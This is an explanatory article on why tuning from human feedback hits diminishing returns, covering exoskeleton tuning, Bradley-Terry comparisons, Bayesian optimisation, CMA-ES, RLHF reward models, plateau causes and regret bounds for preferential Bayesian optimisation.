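# Diminishing returns and plateaus when systems are tuned from human feedback

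## How systems are tuned from human feedback, and what can make progress stop

Human-in-the-loop optimisation adjusts a machine to the people who use it. Software changes the machine's settings, a person tries the result, and the person's response guides the next settings. Engineers use this method to fit prosthetic limbs and exoskeletons, which are motorised braces that help a wearer move, and interface designers use it to adjust input techniques and touch displays. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a related method to turn people's judgements of written answers into a training signal.

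Early rounds of tuning from human feedback often bring large gains, and later rounds much smaller ones. A plateau is a stretch of tuning in which more feedback brings little or no further gain, measured on fresh trials. Most plateaus look alike on a graph, as a line that rises and then flattens, but they can have quite different causes. More or better feedback will help if people's answers are too noisy to separate the remaining options, but not if the machine has no setting that would serve the person better.

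### Settings, trial, response, update

Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) describe the general method for robotic devices in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*. A designer first decides which features of the device the software may change; projects so far have tuned between two and 22 of these parameters. The designer also picks an objective, which is the outcome to improve. In each cycle, the software applies a setting, the person uses the device, a sensor measures or the person reports how well it went, and an algorithm uses that result to choose the next setting.

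Tuning a device from human feedback is attractive because it does not require a working model of the human body. Simulations of muscle and bone cannot yet predict how people respond to most robotic devices, mainly because the nervous system is so hard to simulate, so Slade and colleagues recommend testing on the real person. The drawback is that every data point requires a person's time.

An ankle exoskeleton might have two dials. One sets how hard the motor pushes at each step, from 0 to 10. The other sets when the push peaks, as a percentage of the stride. We assume that each setting has a utility (its worth to the wearer) that is never available to the software. In each round, the wearer walks for two minutes with a new setting and compares it with the old one.

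| | Push strength | Push timing (% of stride) | Hidden utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 45 | 1.0 |
| Round 1 | 6 | 45 | 3.0 |
| Round 2 | 6 | 52 | 4.0 |
| Round 3 | 7 | 52 | 4.1 |

In round 1 the software doubles the strength, the wearer clearly likes it, and the software keeps the change. In round 2 it delays the push, and the wearer again prefers the new setting. In round 3 it adds a little more strength. The wearer hesitates before picking the new setting, and might almost as easily have picked the old one.

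Suppose also that the highest utility these two dials can give this wearer is 4.2. Regret is the utility lost by using the chosen option instead of the best one, so it falls from 3.2 at the start to 1.2, then 0.2, then 0.1. Some researchers add up the regret of every trial, as in *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2025), because a person experiences the bad trials as well as the final setting. Here the sum is 4.7, and more than two thirds of it comes from the starting setting. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the highest possible utility, so researchers can only estimate regret.

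### What the person gives back

The most direct form of response from the wearer is often a body measurement, such as energy burned while walking, muscle activity, or walking speed. Slade and colleagues advise measuring the outcome that matters, since an optimiser will exploit any gap between that outcome and a convenient substitute. Even a well-chosen measurement fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the settings. Measuring for longer averages out more of this fluctuation but leaves time for fewer rounds of tuning, and Slade and colleagues treat the right balance as an open research question.

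A rating is a score that a person gives to one option by itself, such as 4 out of 5. Ratings are easy to collect and average, but they depend on what the person takes a 4 to mean that day. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two options is better. According to Slade and colleagues, people are far more consistent when they compare two recent conditions than when they assign absolute scores. A comparison carries less information, though, because it shows which option is better but not by how much.

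To recover sizes from many such answers, researchers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(A) − u(B)])

In round 1 of the example, the new setting is worth 2.0 more than the old one. Since e^−2 is about 0.135, the chance that the wearer prefers the new setting is 1/1.135, or about 88%. The same calculation gives 73% for round 2, where the difference is 1.0, and 52.5% for round 3, where it is 0.1. That is close to a coin toss, so an optimiser would need a great many answers to tell which setting is better.

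Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, points out that the formula depends only on differences between utilities. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves every probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from a record of comparisons whether both options were excellent or both were poor.

The other property concerns noise. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026), which develops methods for assistive robots, multiplies the utility difference by a sharpness parameter before it enters the formula. Sharpness is high for a careful judge and low for an erratic one. With a sharpness of 0.5, the wearer's 88% in round 1 drops to 73%. But the comparisons reveal only the product of sharpness and utility difference, so an erratic judge comparing very different options can leave the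 same record as a careful judge comparing similar ones. This is one reason it is hard to identify the cause of a plateau from the tuning data alone.

### How an optimiser picks the next setting

Two parameters with ten possible values each give 100 combinations, and 22 such parameters give 10^22, too many to test on a person. Slade and colleagues want an algorithm that runs in real time, tolerates noise, adapts as the person changes, and needs few trials. Most studies of wearable devices have used one of two families of algorithm.

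Bayesian optimisation starts from a surrogate model, which is a statistical model of the unknown objective. The software fits this model to the feedback so far and uses it to choose the next trial. In the ankle example, the surrogate estimates the utility of every combination of strength and timing, including those the wearer has never tried, with a margin of uncertainty for each estimate.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It builds in the assumption that nearby settings have similar values, so a trial at one setting is also informative about its neighbours. The values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly any two of them correlate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) gives the general equations, which simplify for a single noise-free trial. Suppose every setting starts with an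 estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. If a trial returns the value y, a setting whose correlation with the tested one is ρ gets a new estimate of ρy and a new variance of 1 − ρ². If the trial returns 2, a close neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 moves to an estimate of 1.8 with a variance of 0.19, so one trial removes most of the uncertainty about it. A distant setting with a correlation of 0.1 moves only to 0.2 and keeps a variance of 0.99. When responses are noisy, some uncertainty remains even at the setting the person has just tried.

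The other component is an acquisition function, a formula that scores each candidate setting by how useful it would be to try. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best result so far, given the surrogate's estimate and uncertainty. It is large where the estimate is high, and also where the estimate is uncertain enough that the candidate could still beat the best result.

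1. Try a few settings spread across the range.
2. Fit the surrogate to the responses.
3. Try the setting with the highest acquisition score.
4. Add the new response, refit, and repeat until the budget of trials runs out.
5. Return the best setting found, or the one with the highest estimate.

Frazier recommends the method for problems with up to about 20 inputs and at most a few hundred trials. One example is an objective that requires asking a person questions, when that person will tolerate only a limited number. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) explains that researchers in interface design favour the method because it needs fewer user evaluations than the alternatives and few assumptions about the problem. Any such search can be expected to slow down, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the expected improvement from another trial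 shrinks as the estimates around a good setting become more certain.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation is the variant that learns from pairwise comparisons instead of numerical scores. A comparison shows only which setting is better, and after even one comparison the updated beliefs no longer form a Gaussian process, as *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) explains. Software therefore has to approximate those beliefs, because the exact arithmetic above no longer applies. Uncertainty also stays high at settings the person has already tried, because nobody measured their values directly. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason the preferential version needs its own acquisition functions.

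CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is an evolutionary optimiser that samples settings, ranks them by result and moves its sampling distribution towards the best, without mapping the whole range. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the distribution as multivariate normal, which for two dials means an oval cloud of likely settings. In each generation, the optimiser draws a few settings from the cloud, for example six, and the person tries them all. The optimiser then ranks them and uses a weighted average of the better half as the new centre. If the three best push strengths were 7, 6 and 8, in that order, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new centre would be 6.9. The optimiser also stretches the cloud along directions that have produced better results, and widens or narrows it as a whole.

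CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the results, so errors that don't change the ranking do no harm. Slade and colleagues say it tolerates noise and changes in the person because it relies on rankings of the most recent conditions. Older trials affect the search only through the position and shape of the cloud from which new conditions are drawn. This helps if the person has changed since those trials, but otherwise it wastes information. Slade and colleagues consider it unclear which of the two families will do better on a new problem.

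### The version for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is trained on human comparisons of responses. Lambert divides the process into three steps.

Developers begin with a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet, and train it on examples of questions and answers until it reliably follows instructions. Next, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two responses' scores into the probability that a person would choose each one, and the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability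 given to the person's actual choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scored 2.0 above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scored 2.0 below. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly limit this adjustment with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model.

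RLHF is now one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

Tuning a language model follows the same loop as tuning the ankle exoskeleton, but it adjusts billions of internal parameters instead of two dials, and people give their feedback at a different point. The exoskeleton's wearer responds to every new setting. In standard RLHF, as Park and Collins point out, developers gather the comparisons first, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. Progress can therefore stall in two places. The reward model may stop becoming more accurate as comparisons accumulate, and the language model may stop improving as it trains against a fixed reward model.

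### Four causes of a plateau, and a test for each

Explaining why progress stopped requires first confirming that it did. Slade and colleagues call the choice of a stopping rule a substantial open problem, and most optimisations of devices so far have run for a preset time. If progress flattens shortly before the time runs out, that may be a plateau or a run of unlucky trials. Once fresh trials have confirmed a plateau, there are four main possible causes to consider.

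**Rater noise** is variation in a person's judgements or measured responses that does not reflect a real difference between the options. For example, a person wearing the device being tuned may be tired, or a rater may misread an answer. Noise stops progress when the differences still worth finding are smaller than the scatter in the responses. Repeating the same question shows how large that scatter is. If the same setting gets a 4, then a 7, then a 5, a gain of half a point per round can't be detected without averaging many ratings.

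Repeating a question to test for noise needs more care when the feedback comes from comparisons, because even an attentive person will answer inconsistently when two options are nearly equal in quality. The repeated pair should therefore differ clearly in quality, as the starting and tuned settings might. Inconsistent answers about such a pair do suggest noise.

When feedback comes from many people, differences between them complicate it further. If 100 people each compare two responses once, anonymously, and split 50 to 50, they may all have been guessing, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or they may all have found the two equally good on a form that allowed no tie. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous choices cannot distinguish these situations, however many choices are collected. Asking the same people again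 helps, because people who guess will contradict their earlier answer half the time, while people with firm tastes never will. Saravanan and colleagues show that, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1, the chance that two different people disagree, minus the chance that one person disagrees with themselves, equals half the variance in average answers across people. This gap is 0 for the guessers and 50 percentage points for the two firm camps. Detecting people who saw no difference requires a form that lets them say so. The proof assumes that repeat answers are independent given a person's taste, so a rater who remembers their first answer will seem steadier than they are.

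Raters may disagree because they are guessing or because they fall into two camps that prefer different responses. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label", and only the guessing fits that definition. Collecting more answers will average out the guessing but will not reconcile the two camps, because no single response suits both.

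That case belongs under **model limits**, where progress stops because the system's settings cannot express a better solution or a learned model cannot represent what people want. Slade and colleagues warn that if a designer has chosen the parameters badly, the optimiser can find only ineffective solutions, however well it searches. Reward models are also limited because they compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's taste into one number, as Lambert complains in the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

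One way to test for model limits is to enlarge the model or the set of adjustable settings and see whether progress resumes. The ankle exoskeleton could get a third dial for how long the push lasts. A developer could train a larger reward model on the same comparisons and check its predictions on comparisons it has not seen. Signs of a limit often appear before the test. If the best strength is 10 on a dial that stops at 10, for example, the device is probably too weak. If progress resumes after the enlargement, that is fairly clear evidence of a model limit. A lack of progress is weaker evidence against one, because a third dial also makes the space larger, and the search may need more trials than before just to get back to where it was. A fair test therefore gives the enlarged version enough extra trials to search the larger space.

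**Little headroom** is the most welcome explanation for a plateau. Headroom is the gap between the present result and the best one attainable with the available settings or candidates. After round 3, the ankle exoskeleton has a headroom of 0.1, so better feedback could improve the wearer's result by at most 0.1. Adding a third dial might raise the best attainable result from 4.2 to 6, which would give the same device plenty of headroom.

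Since the best achievable performance is unknown, the practical test is to compare the tuned setting with a good generic one, such as the average of what suited earlier users, on fresh trials. If the two perform about equally well, there was probably little to gain from individual tuning. Fresh trials matter because the best score found during the search is partly due to luck, and Slade and colleagues insist on a separate validation for this reason. The test can still mislead, because a search that failed due to noise would also end no better than the generic setting, even if a much better setting was achievable. The conclusion that there was little to gain is safer if several searches from different starting points reach equally good results, and if the final measurement is precise enough to have detected a worthwhile gain.

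**Adaptation** is change in the person during tuning, in skill, body, standards or taste. The causes so far assume the person stays the same. Slade and colleagues describe responses to a new device that unfold over seconds, hours and weeks, from quick adjustments to changes in the muscles. In Park and Collins's simulation of users who learn, the link between a robot's settings and the user's outcomes drifts exponentially from a novice's pattern to an expert's. The time constant is about 67 comparisons, so 95% of the change is over by comparison 200. Halfway through, an optimiser that weighs all its data equally would still be tuning the device partly to suit the novice the user was at the start.

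Grading can also change the grader's own criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), on people who grade the outputs of language models, calls this "criteria drift". For example, a grader who sees a new kind of bad answer adds a rule against it, and the earlier grades no longer match the later ones.

Retesting an old setting later can show whether the person has adapted. If the unchanged starting setting now scores better than it did on the first day, the person has learned, and part of the apparent gain from tuning came from practice. If it scores worse, the person's standards may have risen, and flat ratings may hide real progress. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) shows how to build this retest into a study. Researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, days or weeks apart, and each wave included the same human-written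 idea, without the raters knowing it would return. The scatter of its repeat ratings measures noise, and a shift in its average measures drift, which can be subtracted from the change in scores for new ideas. If new ideas score 1.0 point higher in the second wave but the unchanged idea has also risen by 0.6, only 0.4 remains as a possible improvement.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, apply the same idea to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous language models and may also vote that both are bad. They restrict the analysis to models whose versions never change. In their model of a vote, a person rejects both responses when the better one falls below a threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. A higher threshold produces more rejections without changing which response is better. Absolute verdicts can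 therefore drift while comparisons hold steady, and verdicts on the unchanged models can be used to correct the verdicts on others. Comparisons can also drift if a person's order of preference changes. For example, a novice who likes a gentle push may want a strong one after a week of practice.

Several causes can act at once and affect one another. As headroom shrinks, the remaining differences become harder to distinguish from noise, so a late plateau often involves both. Adding dials relieves a model limit but uses up trials, leaving fewer to average out the noise. Adaptation makes old answers stale just when a large stock of them would be most useful. One well-planned session at the end of tuning can still separate much of this. The person tries the starting setting, a good generic setting and the tuned setting, several times each and in random order. The scatter within each setting measures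 the noise, the difference between tuned and generic helps indicate headroom, and comparing the starting setting's scores with those from the first day reveals adaptation. The session can't identify model limits, because retesting can't show what a dial that the device lacks would have done.

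## Preferential Bayesian optimisation: why each further comparison tells less

In round 3 of the ankle example, the wearer had only a 52.5% chance of picking the better setting, so the software would have to repeat the question many times to identify it. The smaller the improvement, the more repeats it needs, so the number rises steeply as tuning succeeds. Most of this follows from the Bradley-Terry model, whichever algorithm chooses the questions.

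### How many comparisons a difference takes

Suppose A is worth d more than B, on the scale where a difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of winning, and we ask about this pair n times. We accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the options are equal, and we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

If the options were equal, A's share of wins over n comparisons would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A small real difference d raises A's chance of winning to about 0.5 + d/4, because the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its centre. To limit false alarms to 5%, d/4 must equal at least 1.96 standard deviations, and catching 80% of real differences requires another 0.84, for a total of 2.8.

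d/4 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n ≈ 31/d²

The formula gives about 30 comparisons at d = 1, 126 at d = 0.5 and 3,100 at d = 0.1. These figures are slightly too low for large differences, where the logistic curve flattens. The exact number is about 34 at d = 1, and 11 rather than 8 at d = 2. In the ankle example, with two minutes of walking per comparison, confirming the gain of 2.0 from round 1 would take about 20 minutes, and confirming the gain of 0.1 from round 3 would take more than 100 hours.

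An optimiser does not need to reach this standard before every move, since it can tolerate some wrong steps. But at any fixed level of confidence, the number of comparisons needed still grows as 1/d², so halving the difference quadruples that number.

Late comparisons are less useful because the options being compared differ by less. The comparisons do not become less precise. After n comparisons of two nearly equal options, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of about 2/√n, the smallest the Bradley-Terry model allows. The error is larger when one option nearly always wins.

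### Closing in on a peak

Suppose a single dial has a utility of −x² at position x, so its best position is 0. Most smooth peaks have roughly this shape close up, after a change of scale. A setting at distance x from the peak is worth x² less than the peak, so halving the distance cuts the gap in utility to a quarter. The software needs about 31/x⁴ direct comparisons to tell that setting from the peak, so halving the distance multiplies the number of comparisons by 16.

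It is much cheaper to compare two widely spaced points and work out the position of the peak from the shape of the curve. Pick a midpoint m and ask the person to compare m + 1 with m − 1. The difference in utility is

−(m + 1)² + (m − 1)² = −4m

If the midpoint between the two points is exactly on the peak, the points are equally good and the answers split evenly. If the midpoint is 0.1 too high, the lower point is better by 0.4, a difference that takes about 196 comparisons to detect. The difference now shrinks in proportion to the midpoint's distance from the peak, not to the square of that distance, so halving the distance multiplies the comparisons needed by only 4.

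| Distance from the peak | Comparisons, candidate against peak | Comparisons, points one unit either side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 314,000 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 5,000,000 | 785 |

The very large numbers in the middle column matter less than they seem to, because a setting 0.1 away from this peak lowers the person's utility by only 0.01, and few people would want to spend time recovering that.

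### The price of the fitted curve

Working out a peak from two distant points requires an assumption about the shape of the curve between them. Suppose the dial runs from −3 to 3 and the true utility is −x² + 0.2x³. The peak is still at 0, but utility now falls away more gently on the right than on the left. The difference between the points one unit either side of m becomes

−4m + 1.2m² + 0.4

which is zero at m ≈ 0.10. A model that assumes a symmetric peak places it where the answers split evenly, so it puts the peak at about 0.10. More data cannot remove this error. Further answers only narrow the margin of uncertainty around the wrong position.

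The error occurs because the model uses a symmetric curve, and no symmetric curve can represent this person's taste. Moving the two points closer together reduces the error but also brings their utilities closer together, so the rater's choice then depends mostly on noise.

| Distance of each point from the midpoint | Where the symmetric model puts the peak | Comparisons to detect a midpoint that is off by 0.1 |
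|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 785 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 196 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 49 |

Halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter but quadruples the number of comparisons. The widest spacing may be sensible with 50 answers, but it is a poor choice with 1,000. The error lowers the person's utility by about 0.01 at the middle spacing, which hardly matters, and by about 0.2 at the widest.

The other solution is to fit a more flexible curve. A symmetric curve would have the same balance point at any spacing, so if the software tries two spacings and finds balance points at 0.10 and 0.46, that is evidence against symmetry. The software can then add a term for the skew, but it has to estimate that term from the same noisy answers. A Gaussian process can fit almost any smooth shape if it has enough data. Until then, its estimate depends heavily on the assumptions in its kernel, just as the estimate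 here depended on the assumption of symmetry.

### Which pair to ask about

Acquisition functions also have to choose between close and distant pairs. A popular one, EUBO (expected utility of the best option), scores a pair by the utility that the surrogate predicts for the better of its two members. Once the surrogate has located a promising peak, both members of the highest-scoring pair tend to lie very close to it. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for an alternative, the knowledge gradient, which scores a pair by how much the answer should raise the highest utility that the surrogate predicts anywhere. The formula allows for noise in the answer, so it gives low scores to pairs that are very close together. It tends to pick points on either side of the estimated peak, where the answers show the slope.

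Wu and Gardner's experiments, like nearly all in this field, use a simulated rater. Software computes the utility of both options from a formula, adds random noise and reports the winner. The simulated rater's preferences are fixed, with no learning, fatigue or change of taste, so adaptation cannot explain any plateau in these tests. Unlike the simulated rater, human raters also contradict themselves in ways that the noise model leaves out.

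Wu and Gardner used six test functions with two to seven settings. They set the noise so that comparisons among the best 1% of settings came out wrong either 10% or 30% of the time. With the lower noise, the knowledge gradient beat every alternative on all but one function, and with the higher noise it beat nearly all of them over 100 comparisons. In a separate test without noise, EUBO finished marginally closer to the best utility, with a gap of 0.0182 against 0.0191. That fits the arithmetic above, because a close comparison is as reliable as a distant one when answers are always right.

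EUBO also tends to propose two new candidates every time. If A beats B and C beats D, neither answer helps to rank A against C. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KappaSharp*, point out that each isolated pair leaves one direction in which the answers do not constrain the utilities. Only the surrogate's smoothness assumption then relates one pair to another. Comparing A with C would link the pairs but use up part of the budget, so Shao and colleagues correct the surrogate's calculations instead.

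A badly chosen acquisition function can cause a plateau by itself. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain regularity conditions, regret under a generalised EUBO falls to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. They also show that regret can fail to reach zero under qEI, a version of expected improvement often borrowed from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In such a case, further answers to the same kind of question bring no progress, even if the rater is careful and the surrogate is flexible enough. This failure is not inevitable, and a related version of expected improvement did well in Wu and Gardner's tests.

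### A search in rounds, step by step

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm with a tight regret bound. It divides its budget of comparisons into rounds and eliminates candidates at the end of each. With a budget of 256, the rounds have 16, 64, 128 and 48 comparisons.

1. Treat every available setting as a candidate.
2. Find the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain under the surrogate, and ask the person which is better. Repeat until the round is over.
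3. Fit a preference model to the answers from this round. For every pair of candidates, it predicts the chance that the first beats the second, with a margin of error.
4. Discard every candidate that has less than a 50% chance against some other candidate, even after adding the margin of error.
5. Start the next round with the survivors and an empty record of answers.
6. When the budget runs out, return any survivor.

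Within a round, the algorithm chooses questions based on the surrogate's uncertainty and not on the answers so far. This keeps the choice of questions statistically independent of the answers, which allows a narrower margin of error in step 4. The algorithm can then discard poor candidates sooner.

The later rounds compare only candidates of similar utility. This is compatible with Wu and Gardner's advice against close pairs, because settings with similar utility can be far apart on the dial, such as two points on opposite sides of a peak. Their utilities are nearly equal, so the comparison measures the difference as precisely as possible, and a small shift of the pair's midpoint changes that difference a good deal.

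Kayal and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial functions and on Yelp reviews covering 275 restaurants and 20 users. They took utilities from the users' recorded star ratings and simulated the comparisons instead of asking people. Averaged over 60 runs, their algorithm had lower regret than the earlier method MaxMinLCB on every problem. Its regret stayed roughly level during each round and dropped sharply when the round ended and the algorithm discarded candidates. Anyone who stopped it in the middle of a long round would have seen what looked like a plateau shortly before a large improvement.

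### What the regret bound guarantees

Kayal and colleagues count regret over the whole search. For each comparison, they take the chance that the best setting would beat each of the two options shown, subtract one half from each chance, and average the results. Up to a constant factor, this is equivalent to adding up lost utility. They prove that after T comparisons, with high probability, the total is at most of order

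√(Γ(T) × T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Γ(T), the maximum information gain, is the most that T comparisons could reveal about the unknown utility function if someone chose them as informatively as possible. It depends on the kernel, and so on how smooth we assume the function to be, but not on the algorithm.

Dividing by T gives the average regret per comparison, which is at most of order √(Γ(T)/T). For very smooth functions, Γ(T) grows so slowly that we can almost ignore it, so halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons. This is the same rate as in the 31/d² formula. The curve fitted to a single peak does better, since quadrupling the comparisons halves the distance and so quarters the lost utility. This faster rate depends on much stronger assumptions about the function.

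Rougher functions need more comparisons. The Matérn family, a common choice of kernel, has a smoothness parameter ν. With k settings to tune, Γ(T) grows like T^(k/(2ν + k)), so halving the average regret takes 2^(2 + k/ν) times as many comparisons. With ν = 2.5, that is about 7 times as many for two settings and 64 times as many for ten.

The guarantees have improved quickly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, proved the first bound on total regret for this problem. Their algorithm compares each new setting with the previous one, and the bound is of order (Γ(T) × T)^(3/4). Halving the average regret would take about 16 times as many comparisons under that bound, even for very smooth functions, compared with 4 times as many under the newer bound.

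Upper bounds like these limit how slowly regret can fall, so they do not prove that returns must diminish. The evidence for that comes from lower bounds for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where each trial returns a noisy score. For Matérn kernels, the number of scores that any method needs in the worst case grows at the same rate as the number of comparisons in Kayal and colleagues' guarantee. Comparisons should not be able to improve on this rate, because a comparison can be derived from two noisy scores and so gives no more information than they do. Kayal and colleagues call the match informal because the proof for scores assumes a different noise distribution.

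### Same order, different constants

A match in order means that the required numbers of comparisons and scores grow at the same rate, but one may still be many times the other. Suppose we want to measure the difference between two options, and each score carries the kind of random error under which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If the options are nearly equal, we need about 1.2 times as many comparisons as pairs of scores to reach the same precision. If they differ by 5, we need about 46 times as many, because the better option wins 99.3% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from its win rate at a difference of 6.

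Kayal and colleagues measure this effect with a constant, the largest inverse slope of the logistic curve over all possible pairs. The inverse slope is 4 for two equal options and, if utilities range from −5 to 5, more than 22,028 for the most unequal pair. Earlier regret bounds included the square of this constant as a factor. The algorithm that works in rounds avoids such lopsided comparisons by discarding poor candidates, which removes the constant from the leading term of its bound.

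In *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) analyse a simpler method that uses each answer immediately. Before each question, the software draws two random utility functions that are plausible given the answers so far. It finds the best setting under each function and asks the person to compare the two. The functions and their best settings differ widely at first, then become more alike as answers accumulate.

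Their bound is of order Γ(T)√T. It matches the known bound for the same method with numerical scores, but is looser than Kayal and colleagues' by a factor of √Γ(T). For two settings and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, halving the guaranteed average regret takes about 25 times as many comparisons under this bound, and about 7 times as many under Kayal and colleagues'. With five or more settings and the same kernel, the bound does not guarantee that average regret falls.

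The tests showed the opposite. Thompson sampling accumulated much less regret than the round-based algorithm, which explores heavily at first, over 300 comparisons on a function of one setting. The same happened over 800 comparisons in a search for the best of 63 catalysts made from silver, gold and zinc. Bounds of this kind are therefore a poor guide to which method will do better within a realistic budget. Lazzaro and colleagues simulated all the preferences, using recorded hydrogen yields as the catalysts' utilities.

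They also gave ordinary Thompson sampling access to noisy scores, and it had markedly less regret after the same number of trials. They then varied the cost of a score from one to seven times that of a comparison. With a fixed total budget, comparisons were better once scores cost enough. The simulation assumes that scores are as reliable as comparisons, but people tend to compare more consistently than they score, so comparisons may be better even at equal cost.

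### When some comparisons are harder than others

Everything so far assumes that the rater is equally reliable across the whole range of settings. A chemist may judge familiar molecules confidently and guess about exotic ones. Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, revised in 2026, let the noise vary. Before the search, the user names a few examples that they can judge reliably, called anchors. The software computes q(x), the density of anchors around each setting x, and sets the noise variance there to

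a × e^(−q(x))

where a is the overall noise level. In a region with q = 3 the variance is about a twentieth of its value far from any anchor, so detecting a given small difference takes about a twentieth as many comparisons. The acquisition functions then subtract a penalty for noise, which steers the search towards settings that the user can judge.

Sinaga and colleagues tested this on artificial functions with three, four and six settings, and on two problems built from real preference data. One problem used 100 kinds of sushi, 13 of them as anchors chosen to be representative, and the other used 85 sweets, with 12 chocolate ones as anchors. Again, no live person answered questions during the search. On the functions with three and four settings and on the sushi problem, the new methods did better on the main measure, utility minus ten times the noise, but were only competitive with the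 standard methods on utility alone. The result on utility alone is more informative, because the new methods aim for almost exactly what the main measure scores. On the sweets, most of the new methods improved both measures. With six settings, only one variant stayed clearly competitive, probably because a handful of anchors cannot cover so large a space.

Anchors close to the best setting sped up the search, because the user could then judge reliably where it mattered most. But if the best setting is unfamiliar to the user, the penalty pushes the search away from it. Progress might then stop at a good familiar option, even though a better one exists within the range of the dials.

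A person may also be unable to perceive a difference between two options. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third answer, "can't tell", and a threshold for the smallest difference the person notices. In its model, the person perceives the difference in utility plus random noise. If the result is above the threshold, they choose the new option. If it is below minus the threshold, they choose the old one, and anywhere in between they say they can't tell. The software updates its estimate of the threshold as the answers come in.

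An answer of "can't tell" is more useful than a forced guess because it is evidence that the two options have similar utilities. Under this model, the most informative candidates are those that probably differ from the previous option by about the threshold, and the acquisition function scores them higher than near-copies.

Erarslan and colleagues first used seven test functions and simulated raters who behaved exactly as the model assumes. The table shows the average regret after 30 iterations on four of these functions for EUBO, their method with the threshold fixed at zero, and their full method.

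| Test function | "Can't tell" answers for random pairs | EUBO | Threshold fixed at zero | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Levy13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

Results varied a lot between runs, but the full method had the lowest average regret on all seven functions. It also ranked random pairs of settings more accurately, with 90.2% correct on Branin compared with 69.1% for EUBO. When the simulated rater could always tell the options apart, EUBO had the lowest regret. On the two functions where Erarslan and colleagues varied the threshold, modelling it began to help once about 10% of random pairs were indistinguishable. The advantage disappeared when the rater could hardly ever tell the options apart, as on Levy13 when the threshold made 94% of the answers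 "can't tell".

The same study also had three human operators tune the temperature, water feed and screw speed of an extruder, a machine that turns plant protein into a fibrous meat substitute. Each new setting took five to ten minutes to produce a sample, and the operators had to judge samples while warm, so they compared each one only with the previous one. Each operator completed 30 iterations, the first 15 with settings fixed in advance, and answered "can't tell" two to four times. The searches converged between iterations 25 and 29. All three operators were satisfied with the result, and none found anything better in one to four further attempts by hand.

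This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the researchers measured progress by the gap to the final recommendation, and that gap has to reach zero at the end. The attempts by hand are more informative. They suggest that an experienced person could not easily have found a much better setting, though four attempts cannot rule out one elsewhere in the range.

### Many settings at once

Erarslan and colleagues tuned at most six settings. With dozens, a global search uses most of its comparisons on combinations that turn out to be poor. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) presents three methods that stay near a promising combination of settings and improve on it.

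The simplest, TuRPBO, searches inside a box around the best settings so far, called a trust region. The box grows after several successes in a row and shrinks after several failures. GIPBO uses nearby comparisons to estimate the direction in which utility rises fastest, then takes a step that way. PrefSQP also estimates how the slope changes, then jumps towards the peak of the resulting curve. This extends the fitted curve from earlier in this section to many settings, and it depends even more heavily on assumptions. A general quadratic in 102 settings has 5,355 coefficients besides the constant, far more than a few hundred comparisons can determine, so the rest of the information has to come from the kernel.

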